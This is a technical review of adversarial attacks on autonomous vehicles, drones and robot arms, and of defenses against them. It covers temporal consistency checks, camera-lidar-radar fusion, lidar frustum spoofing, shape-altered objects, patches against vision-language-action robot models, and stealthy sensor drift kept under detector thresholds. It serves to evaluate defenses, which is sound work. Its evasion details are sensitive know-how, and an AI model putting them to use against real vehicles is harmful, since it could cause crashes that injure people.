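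The check is fast, taking an estimated 24 milliseconds in total, including 5 for the comparison. Its main weakness is that it was tested only on fake objects that lasted for one scan. You et al. assume an attacker who knows the defense, but such an attacker would try to keep the fake car in place. After about a second, the car would appear in all 20 scans that the motion model uses, and the model might start to predict it. They leave this attack to future work, although they cite a demonstration of lidar spoofing against a moving vehicle. They also expect the check to miss an object hidden from the lidar from the start, because its absence is consistent over time.

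### Learned detectors over frames and cameras

The three checks above use hand-chosen rules, such as a limit on change or a match between label and motion. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to recognize attacks. The network takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two moments, 0.05 seconds apart. One part compares the cameras with each other, and another compares the two moments. A final layer labels the current images as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, colored stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or digital changes that create ghost objects.

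In the CARLA driving simulator, AD² labeled all 4,450 test samples correctly, with no false alarms among the 1,780 normal ones. Even if the normal samples were independent, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

The perfect score also applies only to the three attacks in the training data, none of which is a patch. Sahu and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector that wasn't trained on examples of the attacks. It partly separated blurred images from normal ones, but images with stripes or ghost objects were mixed in with the normal ones. A learned detector may therefore miss a kind of attack it hasn't seen.

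It is also unclear how much AD² relies on consistency. Some test samples contained an attack at both moments. Others contained an attack only at the first moment, and AD² had to label these as normal. A network that relied only on change over time would get many of these samples wrong. AD² probably learned to recognize the blur, stripes and ghost objects themselves. Sahu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and argue that an adaptive attack would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals.

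The driving tests also show a problem with waiting for several alarms in a row before responding. Blurring one frame in every 11, about twice a second, reduced one driving system's score from 100 to 36. Each result comes from a single route, so the exact score is uncertain. Because the blurred frames are never consecutive, even a perfect detector would never raise two alarms in a row, and a defense that waits for two would never respond.

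### Attacks that stay consistent

Xie and colleagues designed an attack on drones that follow a person. These drones move to keep the tracker's box around the person the same size in the picture. An umbrella with a printed pattern makes the tracker lock onto a smaller area, so the drone responds as if the person had moved away and flies closer. In one version, the researchers also constrained the false boxes to change plausibly over time. They tested both versions on recorded video with four trackers.

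| Condition | PercepGuard raises an alarm | VOGUES raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Harmless umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Original attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Adapted attack | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted attack almost completely defeated PercepGuard. The label was still "pedestrian", and a small box that moves smoothly can belong to a pedestrian farther away, so the label and the track agreed. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it raised one more often for a harmless umbrella, so its alarms did not help distinguish the attack from the umbrella.

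Adapting the attack to the two defenses did little to weaken it. On the most strongly affected tracker, the original attack scored 78.7% on a measure of how much the box shrank, compared with 76.8% for the version adapted to PercepGuard and 69.4% for the version adapted to VOGUES. On another tracker, both adapted versions did better than the original. Xie and colleagues also used their umbrellas against three commercial drones, but those trials didn't test the adapted versions or either defense.

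An attack can also evade PercepGuard without being designed to. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car. A passing vehicle's lidar system still recognized the car but slightly misjudged its position and direction. The vehicle then predicted that the parked car was about to pull out, and in some trials it braked hard. PercepGuard raised an alarm in only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. It checks whether an object's motion fits its label, and here the label was correct and the attack shifted the car's bounding box by no more than about a meter.

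Lou and colleagues then built a check for the one thing that did change sharply, the car's apparent direction. A car can turn only as fast as its speed and steering allow, so the largest possible change of direction between two frames is

Δh = v · Δt · tan(θ) / L

where v is the car's speed, Δt the time between frames, θ the largest steering angle and L the distance between the axles. With their values of 1 radian for θ and 2.5 meters for L, and frames half a second apart, a car moving at 1 meter per second can turn by at most 18 degrees. If at least two frames exceed the limit, the check labels the scene as an attack and replaces the impossible readings with predicted ones.

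This check caught 178 of the 400 attacks and reduced the share of predicted collisions from 40% to 25%. It helps more than PercepGuard but misses over half of the attacks it was built to catch. The limit grows with speed. At 10 meters per second it is 178 degrees, so an almost complete reversal of direction would pass. For a parked car, the limit is close to zero, and ordinary measurement noise could exceed it. Lou and colleagues tested the check only on attacked scenes, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

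Patches on billboards and bus shelters can also defeat a vote across frames. Fernandez and colleagues concluded that a vote over three to five frames would fail because the unsafe advice in their tests came in runs of six to eight frames. They didn't run such a vote, but the arithmetic supports their conclusion, since six wrong frames in a row completely fill a five-frame window twice. Sampling faster than their two frames a second wouldn't help, because it would only add wrong frames to the same three seconds. A majority vote would need more than six seconds of video to outvote a three-second error. A car at 30 km/h travels 50 meters in six seconds, but in the crosswalk test the patch became visible only 30 meters away.

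All of these attacks work because a consistency check can't distinguish an error that persists across frames from a correct detection. An ordinary detection error often depends on a chance detail, such as a reflection, and disappears when the view changes slightly. But attackers usually optimize a printed patch for many viewing conditions at once, which also makes its errors similar from one frame to the next.

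PercepGuard and VOGUES force an attacker to keep the false object's label, size and movement plausible together, and they can catch attackers who don't try. Their results don't support a claim as broad as the subtitle of Muller, Wang and colleagues' 2025 article, *Spatiotemporal Consistency: A Universal Defense Against Attacks on Autonomous Systems*.

### Do tracking and memory protect by themselves?

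Many vehicles already combine information over time to detect objects more accurately. Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, tested whether this also protects against patches. Their detector takes four images, half a second apart, and finds the cars in the latest one. On one driving dataset, a patch covering about 1% of the image reduced the detector's average precision for cars from 73.2 to 6.2 out of 100. On another, it fell from 74.8 to 13.6.

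A longer history did help somewhat. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that attacks weakened as they increased the number of images from two to four, while precision on clean images rose from 52.2 to 73.2. In a separate test with faint noise instead of a patch, altering only the latest image did much less damage than altering all four. But a printed patch stays where it is, so after a second and a half it is in all four images, and the older ones carry the same error.

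A tracker uses explicit rules, so its protection is easier to calculate. Suppose a tracker runs at ten frames a second, starts a track after three detections in a row, and drops it after five misses in a row. A single false detection then has no effect, and a tracked pedestrian stays tracked through a gap of up to four frames. If a patch hid the pedestrian in 75% of frames, and each frame were independent, the chance of missing any particular five frames in a row would be 24%. If the patch hid the pedestrian continuously for three seconds, the tracker would drop the track after the first half second. If the patch were already hiding the pedestrian when they came into view, and kept doing so, no track would start.

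Tracking can also make the effects of a brief attack last longer. Lou and colleagues describe earlier attacks, called tracker hijacking, that shift the box around a roadside object so that its track appears to move into the road. A tracker estimates speed from past positions, so it may keep predicting this false movement after the detector recovers.

Remembering traffic signs involves a similar trade-off. A speed limit still applies after the sign has left the camera's view, so a car has to remember it. Suppose the car reads a sign 20 times as it approaches and stores the sign if it recognizes it even once. If a patch hides the sign 95% of the time and the readings are independent, the car still has a 64% chance of recognizing the sign at least once. The frame-by-frame success rate therefore makes the patch look more effective than it is. The patch has to work in almost every frame to hide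 the sign reliably.

If a car stores a sign after recognizing it just once in 20 readings, a forged sign that works in only 5% of frames has a 64% chance of entering the car's memory, and may then affect the car's speed long after it has driven past. Requiring three recognitions lowers that chance to about 8%, but it makes real signs easier to hide. A patch that hides a sign in 95% of frames would then succeed in 92% of approaches, up from 36%.

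## Does combining several sensors stop an attack?

Combining several sensors can stop an attack on one of them, but only if the others measure the same thing and are enough on their own. In one large simulated test, most camera-lidar systems ignored crudely forged lidar points, but nearly all failed when the forged points lined up with a real car. An object designed to fool every sensor at once can defeat the combination.

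### When a majority can outvote a false reading

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the car ahead as 20, 20.5 and 60 meters, and the 60 is an attacker's false reading. The average is badly wrong at 33.5 meters, but the median, or middle value, is 20.5 meters. Even if the attacker changes the false reading to 5 or 500 meters, the median stays between 20 and 20.5 meters.

In general, the median of n readings tolerates s false ones if

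n ≥ 2s + 1

With exactly 2s + 1 sensors, s readings lie on each side of the median. If the median were higher than every genuine reading, it and the s readings above it would be s + 1 false readings, one more than the attacker controls. The median can't be lower than every genuine reading for the same reason, so it always lies between the lowest and highest genuine readings.

A system that takes the median of its sensors' readings needs five sensors to tolerate two false readings. With only three, a correct reading of 20 and false readings of 60 and 60.5 give a median of 60. With two sensors, readings of 20 and 60 show that something is wrong, but not which sensor to believe.

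Taking a majority vote among sensors fails if one physical object deceives them all. It also fails if the sensors measure different things. A camera records direction and appearance, lidar records distance and shape, and radar records distance and the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. If forged lidar points place a car 10 meters away and a single camera shows a car in that direction, the image doesn't directly contradict the distance. A vehicle with one camera, one lidar and one radar has only two direct measurements of distance, so if one is false, the other can't outvote it.

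### How fusion combines the sensors

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one description of the scene. Decision-level fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and uses a rule to merge the detectors' lists of objects. The rule determines which attacks the system resists. The table is for hypothetical detectors that each miss 5% of real objects, report a false object in 1% of cases, and make errors independently of one another.

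| Rule for reporting an object | Missed, no attack | False object, no attack | Missed, attacker hides it from one sensor | False object, attacker forges it in one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 0.25% | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| Both of two sensors detect it | 9.75% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Two of three sensors detect it | 0.7% | 0.03% | 9.75% | 2% |

With two sensors, a designer has to choose between making objects hard to hide and making them hard to forge. A third sensor that can detect the same objects protects against both hiding and forgery. Real errors are less independent than assumed in the table, since a distant or half-hidden pedestrian is hard for every sensor to detect.

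In feature-level fusion, a neural network extracts numerical features from each sensor's data, merges them and detects objects from the merged features, without a vote between sensors. Training determines how much weight each sensor gets, and training only on genuine data doesn't teach the network when to discount one. Corrupted camera features can therefore outweigh good lidar features. Most recent camera-lidar models use this design because it is more accurate.

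Data-level fusion adds information from one sensor to the input of another. Cascaded fusion is a related design in which a camera model draws a box around each object and a second network processes the lidar points in that direction. Forged lidar points outside every box have little effect. But if a patch stops the camera model from drawing a box, the second network never processes the lidar points that would reveal the object.

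### Forged lidar points that agree with the camera

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how well fusion protects against forged lidar points. They first simulated a naive attacker, who adds up to 200 points in the shape of a car without accounting for the camera image. With no added defense, this attack generally worked less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion models. It worked more often against the fourth, EPNET, but nearly 40% of that model's detections were false even without an attack.

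They then tested an attack that exploits the fact that a camera can't measure distance. A box around a car in the image corresponds to a widening pyramid of space in front of the camera, called a frustum, and the car could be anywhere along it. The frustum attack places forged points inside a real car's frustum, in front of or behind the car. The image shows a car in that direction, so the two sensors appear to agree.

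Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million such attacks on the four fusion models and three models that use only lidar. In six of the seven models, at least one combination of point count and position produced a false detection for almost every real car between 15 and 60 meters away. The seventh was less vulnerable beyond 40 meters. An attacker on the road can't try every combination, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

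The attack could fool the models even when there was more genuine data than forged data. In one case, a fusion model relied on 20 forged points and missed the real car, which had 238 genuine points. At 35 meters, the attacker could hide about half of real cars from every model except EPNET.

Two existing checks on lidar data failed to stop most of the attacks that had succeeded against fusion models. CARLO, which rejects an object if too many laser pulses seem to pass through it, missed at least 99.7% of them. Shadow-Catcher, which checks whether an object casts a plausible lidar shadow, missed 58% to 91% and also rejected 64% to 97% of genuine objects. Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild both defenses from their descriptions. Their results for Shadow-Catcher were worse than the original ones, partly because the original test used the objects' true positions, which a car doesn't know.

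An attacker who knows about CARLO can use it to hide a real car. The attacker forges lidar points behind the car, so pulses seem to pass through it and CARLO deletes the car as a fake. The attack worked over 40% of the time at 50 meters.

Hallyburton and colleagues also tested the false detections against a tracker designed to reject implausible jumps. Over two simulated seconds, the tracker accepted eight of ten and predicted a collision in just over a second. In a test of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, forged points in front of a real car triggered emergency braking.

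The physical evidence is weaker because the researchers produced stable forged points behind a real car only while the spoofing device and the lidar under attack both stood still. Keeping a laser aimed at a moving vehicle's lidar is harder, and they did not demonstrate it. A radar might expose the attack by measuring the real car's distance, but the tests combined lidar only with cameras. Authenticating lidar pulses would reject forged echoes before the sensor data is fused.

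### One object that hides from camera and lidar

Combining cameras with lidar is often recommended as a defense because a sticker barely affects lidar and a laser aimed at the lidar may not fool the camera. But an object's shape affects both sensors. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called MSF-ADV, in which an optimization program moves the surface of an ordinary object by a few centimeters until neither the camera detector nor the lidar detector recognizes it. The attacker needs full knowledge of both detectors.

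Cao and colleagues tested altered versions of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car in 100 recorded street scenes each. They used four combinations of camera and lidar detectors from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Each combination had recognized the normal object in every scene, but both of its detectors missed the altered version in 91% to 100% of scenes. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone only 8% of the time, so ordinary damage doesn't explain the result.

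Both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their results could have recovered it. Toy cars designed for one combination of models also worked against another about 75% of the time, so an attacker may not need the exact models in the target vehicle.

The researchers 3D-printed an altered cone at about one-seventh of its real size and placed it on a miniature road. The camera and lidar detectors both missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected a normal cone at 19. In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal one every time. The researchers did not test a full-size object against both sensors on a road, nor did they test feature-level fusion.

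The best defense the researchers tried, smoothing the sensor data, lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. In a separate test with the bench, retraining one camera model on altered objects lowered the success rate to 69%. The researchers did not adapt the attack to either defense, so an attacker who knew about the defenses would probably succeed more often.

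Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars in different positions. The attacker would have to find a shape that works against more detectors and from more angles. But changing an object's shape also changes its radar echoes, so a third sensor might make the attack harder without preventing it.

### Patches that affect only the camera

Sensor fusion should help most against printed patches, which leave the lidar data almost unchanged. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two camera-lidar models, TransFusion and BEVFusion, with five camera-only models. The table shows average precision out of 100 for the two fusion models and BEVFormer, the most accurate camera-only model. The patches covered 10% of the box around each object.

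| Model | No attack | Patch made for each object in each image | One patch for each kind of object | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 37.0 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 24.2 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 29.1 | 61.4 | 66.6 |
| TransFusion | 67.2 | 46.5 | 65.0 | 66.4 |

Fusion clearly helped against the patches, and it also nearly doubled accuracy when there was no attack. The patches in the third column are the most harmful, but they are made separately for each camera frame, and an attacker can't reprint a patch that often. Patches made once for all cars or all pedestrians barely affected the fusion models.

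A patch made for one particular object is more dangerous than a general one. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six camera-lidar models through the camera alone, with full access to the models. Patches attached to a target object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. For one of the models, TransFusion, the score fell from 0.655 to 0.070, whereas Zhu and colleagues' general patches lowered the same model's precision by only about two points. The studies used different patches and measures, but much of the difference is probably because the targeted patch had to work on only one object.

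Lowering an object's detection score hides the object only if the score falls below the threshold for reporting a detection. A lower threshold would keep more of these objects but also let in more false detections.

Cheng and colleagues also placed patches on the road, away from any object. These lowered average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 for one model and from 0.886 to 0.553 for another, but had almost no effect on the other four. Both vulnerable models were versions of BEVFusion, which merges camera and lidar features on a top-down map and proposes objects from it. TransFusion makes its early proposals from lidar alone, so a patch on the road has less influence.

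Zhu and colleagues found that TransFusion resisted disturbed images better than BEVFusion, while BEVFusion resisted disturbed lidar data better. Relying more on one sensor protects against attacks on the other but makes attacks on the favored sensor more damaging, so the better design depends on which sensor the attacker can reach.

Cheng and colleagues' physical test was limited. They photographed pedestrians with a printed patch and substituted the photographs for the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames, but kept the original lidar data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed, but not that it works against a moving car whose camera and lidar record the same scene. The road patches were also designed for a particular place where the car is stopped, such as an intersection.

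### Why radar did not rescue a blurred camera

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two camera-radar systems that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They applied eight kinds of blur or lens distortion to the front camera's images. Separately, they falsified the radar's distances, added false points or removed real ones. None of the disturbances was an optimized patch or required knowledge of the models.

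The table shows some of the results as percentage changes. It gives a range for RC-PDA because the study lists two sets of camera results for it.

| System | Measure | Mild vertical blur | Strong vertical blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection precision | −20% | −25% | −4% |
| CRN | Detection precision | −14% | −25% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +37% to +48% | +116% to +175% | +21% |
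| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +251% | +412% | +13% |
| DORN | Distance error | +104% | +333% | +17% |

The study found that camera disturbances harm both distance estimation and object detection, and that even moderate ones cause severe errors. Radar disturbances affect distance estimates less and hardly affect object detection.

The 25% loss in detection probably understates the damage in front of the car, because the researchers disturbed only the front camera of the dataset's six. At their strongest, seven of the eight camera disturbances reduced RADIANT's precision to almost the same level, between 0.270 and 0.272. This is most likely because RADIANT lost nearly everything the front camera contributed and the remaining score came from the other five.

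Radar attacks had little effect, and even removing 70% of the radar points lowered detection precision by only about 3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that these systems rely mainly on the camera and discard radar points that don't match objects found in the image. That filter blocks forged radar points, but it also keeps the radar from adding back a pedestrian the camera model missed.

Lidar is a better backup for a camera than radar. In Zhu and colleagues' test, motion blur lowered the precision of the two camera-lidar models by less than 3%. The studies used different amounts of blur, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But lidar records enough points to locate most objects without a camera, while the radar data in these tests were much sparser.

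### Giving a suspect sensor less weight

Zhou and colleagues propose that a vehicle continuously estimate how reliable each sensor is and reduce the influence of a suspect one. For distance, they suggest this measure of disagreement:

e = |d₁ − d₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂ + ε)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances according to the camera and the radar, σ₁ and σ₂ are their estimated uncertainties, and ε again prevents division by zero. Suppose the camera gives 23 meters with an uncertainty of 4 meters, and the radar gives 20 meters with an uncertainty of 0.5 meters. The disagreement is 3 / 4.5, or about 0.7, which is normal. If a forged radar signal gives 60 meters, the disagreement rises to 8.2.

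The measure doesn't show which reading is wrong, and the estimated uncertainties can be misleading because a forged signal may look very precise. Weighting each reading by 1/σ², a common way to combine two readings, gives 59.4 meters in this example, almost exactly the distance the attacker wants.

The proposed design can also compare each sensor's readings with a prediction from earlier frames. If the camera matches the prediction and the radar doesn't, the system gives the radar less weight. In severe cases, it switches to the camera alone or relies mainly on radar. Like other checks over time, this one is vulnerable to an attacker who moves a false object gradually, as the frustum test showed with its tracker.

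Zhou and colleagues did not build or test the design, so its accuracy with and without an attack is unknown. They recommend testing it on disturbances absent from its training data and measuring whether it gives less weight to the disturbed sensor.

Dropping the wrong sensor could greatly reduce accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues blanked three of the six cameras, their camera-lidar models lost little accuracy. Losing the lidar would probably be much worse, since the best camera-only model scored 37.0, compared with 67.2 and 68.5 for the fusion models. An attacker could therefore do a lot of harm by making good lidar data look suspicious.

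### Extra hardware and genuine disagreements

Each sensor needed to meet the 2s + 1 condition adds equipment, power use and data to process. In decision-level fusion, it also adds another detector to run.

The sensors have to be aligned in space and time. If a camera and a lidar point in directions that differ by half a degree, their measured positions for an object 50 meters away differ by 44 centimeters, about the width of a pedestrian. If one sensor records 50 milliseconds after the other, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 centimeters between the two recordings. The software can correct for known differences, but a knock to a camera can change its alignment.

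Even perfectly aligned sensors sometimes disagree. Lidar pulses spread out with distance, so a car that returns 238 points at 25 meters would return only about 15 at 100 meters. The camera might then show a car that the lidar detector misses. A lidar on the roof can also detect a pedestrian whom a parked car hides from a lower camera.

Weather and darkness also affect sensors differently. Radar works well in rain and fog, which can obscure a camera's view. In Zhu and colleagues' test, rain did not lower the camera-lidar models' precision, but TransFusion's precision fell from 67.3 by day to 39.8 at night. Lidar supplies its own light, so the drop may come from the camera or from other differences between the day and night scenes.

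A consistency check has to tolerate ordinary disagreements between sensors, or it will raise constant false alarms, but an attacker can exploit that tolerance. If the system accepts differences of up to one meter, a forged signal can shift an object's apparent position by nearly a meter without raising an alarm. That may be enough to make a parked car appear to extend into the vehicle's lane.

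## Can a machine check its sensors against its own motion?

A machine can detect many attacks by checking its sensors against its own motion. In one test, such a check raised a robot arm's successes under attack from 5 to 16 out of 20 trials. But every check has to tolerate some noise, and an attacker who keeps each false reading within that tolerance can gradually lead a drone or car meters off course. The check for robot arms also misses patches that change only how the model perceives other objects.

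### Where the arm is and where the model perceives it

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* uses a robot arm's joint sensors, which work independently of the camera, to check the model's vision. Its defense, VPC, targets patches that work across many tasks. These patches tend to disrupt how the model perceives the robot itself.

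Like RECLAIM, VPC first uses the arm's joint angles and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It does this only for the wrist and gripper. The VLA divides the image into a grid of cells, and VPC marks the cells that should contain those parts.

VPC then estimates where the model perceives the arm. The VLA's vision encoder converts each cell into a list of numerical features. From 1,000 clean frames for each group of tasks, VPC learns the normal range of these features for arm cells and for background cells. For each cell k of a new image, it computes

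Rₖ = D_B(k) − D_R(k)

where D_B is the squared distance between the cell's features and the average background features, and D_R is the squared distance to the average arm features. Both distances are scaled by the normal variation. VPC converts these scores into weights πₖ that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the most arm-like cells. The alarm score is

D = √(Σ πₖ dₖ²)

where dₖ is the distance from cell k to the nearest marked cell. If all the weight is on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch eight cells away attracts 10% of the weight, D is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5 cells. The score also rises if a patch suppresses the features of the real arm, because the weight then shifts to other cells.

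The researchers set the alarm threshold without adversarial patches, by adding random noise patches to clean images and allowing false alarms on fewer than 5% of them. At that threshold, VPC detected 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames.

After an alarm, VPC calculates which cells outside the arm contribute most to the score. It hides them from the vision encoder one at a time until the score falls below the threshold or VPC reaches its limit on hidden cells. A false alarm therefore hides part of one image but doesn't stop the robot.

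### How much performance the arm check restores

The detection results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. VPC's AUROC, averaged over the four LIBERO task suites, ranged from 0.950 to 0.999 across the attacks and the two models. In the worst suite for each attack, AUROC ranged from 0.911 to 0.997.

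One attack added a second, natural-looking robot arm to the image. VPC detected this "phantom" arm with an average AUROC of 0.974 on OpenVLA. Jedi and LGS, which search for unusual texture, scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

The table shows average task success over 400 simulated runs per condition.

| Model | Attack | Success without VPC | Success with VPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 68% | 68% |
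| OpenVLA | Patch by Fu and colleagues | 2% | 62% |
| OpenVLA | UADA patch | 0% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | Phantom arm | 4% | 60% |
| π0 | None | 92% | 92% |
| π0 | Patch by Fu and colleagues | 21% | 89% |
| π0 | Phantom arm | 45% | 83% |

VPC restored most of the lost performance and had almost no effect on clean runs. RECLAIM reached a 52.9% success rate under UADA in a separate test with a similar clean success rate. VPC probably does better because it uses joint angles as a reference, which the patch can't alter, although differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap.

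The detection step needs little extra computation because it reuses features the model already computes. After an alarm, VPC does much more work, computing gradients on 16 noisy copies of the image and rerunning the vision encoder for each cell it hides. The study calls the method lightweight but gives no running times, so it is unclear how much a continuous attack would slow the robot.

In the physical test, OpenVLA controlled a WidowX arm to put a toy duck into a bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and VPC. VPC detected the attack in all 20 defended trials. If the defense had no effect, a difference of at least 11 successes would occur in about one in 800 such experiments. The result is much stronger evidence than CertVLA's gain of two trials in ten, though it covers only one task and one kind of patch.

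### Patches that leave the arm's image intact

VPC was also tested against two adaptive attacks based on UADA. One added a penalty for changing the arm's features, and the other added VPC's alarm score to its objective. With a small penalty, the patches still disrupted the robot, but VPC detected them. With a large penalty, they were harder to detect but did little more harm than random noise.

These tests are more informative than a test with ready-made patches, but they used only one family of attacks, one model (OpenVLA) and one task suite (Spatial). UADA also tends to create arm-like features, which VPC detects, so an attacker who began with a different kind of patch might not face the same trade-off.

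VPC's designers acknowledge that a patch could corrupt the perception of an object and leave the arm's image intact. If a patch makes a bottle seem ten centimeters to the left of where it is, the model still perceives the arm correctly, so the alarm score stays low while the robot reaches for the wrong place. The designers argue that such patches require detailed knowledge of the task and may not transfer to other tasks. This gives limited protection to a factory robot that repeats the same task all day, because an attacker can easily learn the task.

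The formula also suggests that VPC could miss a sticker on the gripper itself. The sticker would occupy cells VPC has marked, so their distance is zero and they add nothing to the score. VPC also never hides marked cells. The published placement tests begin one cell away from the arm, where AUROC was at least 0.90.

VPC also depends on the camera staying in place. Rotating the view by 5 degrees without updating the stored camera position gave an AUROC of about 0.95, almost as high as for an attack. This could usefully warn that someone has knocked the camera, but VPC might respond by hiding parts of a good image.

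### Residuals in vehicles and drones

A car usually has no arm in its camera view, but it can measure its own motion in other ways. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and the controller keeps a record of its commands. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) infers from the sensors which command the robot carried out and compares it with the command the controller sent, which can reveal tampering with the motors. It also compares position estimates from different sensors, which can reveal a forged reading.

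The residual is the difference between a sensor's reading z and the reading ẑ predicted from the machine's motion:

r = z − ẑ

Many vehicles predict the reading with a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of position and speed and of how uncertain that estimate is. When a new position reading arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way toward it. For a single coordinate, the new estimate is

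ẑ + K · r, with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor. The filter therefore trusts the sensor more when its own prediction is uncertain.

Before using the reading, the filter can apply a chi-square test:

χ² = r² / (P + R)

The machine rejects or limits the reading if χ² exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841. If the uncertainties are accurate and the errors follow a normal distribution, 5% of genuine readings have a χ² above 3.841.

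The chi-square test treats each reading separately, so it can miss a small error that persists. A cumulative sum detector adds up the residuals over time:

Cₖ = max(0, Cₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. With b = 0.5 meters and τ = 3 meters, a steady residual of 0.8 meters adds 0.3 meters to C per reading and triggers an alarm at the eleventh reading. A steady residual of 0.5 meters adds nothing, so it never triggers an alarm.

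A lower allowance or threshold limits what an attacker can do undetected but causes more false alarms. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) describes the same trade-off for traffic control, where disturbances and vehicles outside the system's control make more attacks undetectable.

### Control invariants and patient attackers

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, developed a detector based on control invariants, equations that describe how a particular vehicle normally responds to its controller. They recorded test missions and fitted two equations:

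x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here x is the vehicle's state, u its target, x′ the next state and y the predicted output, such as the roll angle. The matrices A, B, C and D depend on the vehicle and its control software. The detector averages the squared difference between measured and predicted outputs over a window of a few seconds, and raises an alarm if the average is too high. At the end of each window, it resets the error to zero and restarts the prediction from the latest measured state.

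Choi and colleagues tested the detector on 11 combinations of vehicle and software, some real and some simulated. For each combination, it raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions and caught every attack in another 20, after 0.2 seconds on average. It added less than 2.3% to the running time of the control software. In simulation, the error stayed small in winds below 25 meters per second, which is storm force.

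These attacks were mostly abrupt. The researchers inserted them through software, for example by replacing the roll angle with random values or shifting the measured heading by 30 degrees. One quadrotor's threshold was 91 over a window of 2.6 seconds. As published, the algorithm would not raise an alarm for a steady roll error of up to √91, or about 9.5 degrees. The reset also helps a patient attacker, because each new prediction starts from a measured state that may already be false.

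Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, exploited this tolerance. Data from five to seven missions was enough for them to learn a vehicle's equations, and they then kept the false readings below the detector's threshold. A real quadrotor protected by control invariants ended up 11 meters off course on a 50-meter mission. A Kalman filter detector with a tighter threshold reduced the deviation to 8 meters, and using both detectors together reduced it no further. On a simulated 5-kilometer mission, the deviation exceeded 100 meters.

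With the much lower threshold that Choi and colleagues had calculated for another drone, the simulated deviation on a 50-meter mission fell to 4 meters. But the threshold also has to allow for the detector's own prediction errors. When the quadrotor began to land, the predicted roll angle was off by as much as 11 degrees even without an attack, so an attacker could make larger changes without being detected. Dash and colleagues suggest different thresholds for steady flight, takeoff and landing, though they did not test this.

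Their attacker had malicious code on the vehicle and could change the readings precisely. Someone who disturbs a gyroscope with sound from outside has much less control. Choi and colleagues argue that an outside attacker would also struggle to imitate normal motion to avoid detection without knowing the vehicle's next maneuver, but a delivery drone's route may be easy to predict.

Later work focused more on recovery. In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues report no false alarms and say that vehicles completed 83% of missions under attack, compared with 13% for an earlier recovery method. They claim to limit stealthy attacks but not to prevent them. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) uses a diagnosis of the attack to guide recovery.

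### Why inertial sensors detect jumps better than slow pulls

Accelerometers and gyroscopes can expose a forged satellite position because they work without radio signals. To get a position from an accelerometer, a computer adds up acceleration to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance. A small constant error, or bias, therefore grows with the square of time:

position error = ½ · bias · t²

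An uncorrected accelerometer bias of 0.05 meters per second squared causes a position error of 2.5 centimeters after one second, 2.5 meters after ten seconds, and 90 meters after a minute. This bias can't explain a ten-meter jump in the satellite position within one second, but if an attacker moves the false position away with a steady acceleration of 0.05 meters per second squared, the difference between the satellite and inertial positions looks exactly like sensor bias.

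Such a slow pull can still cause a crash. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) calculate that a car on a local road leaves the pavement after a sideways deviation of about 0.9 meters. At this acceleration, the false position would drift that far in six seconds. A sensor with a tenth of the bias would extend the time only to 19 seconds.

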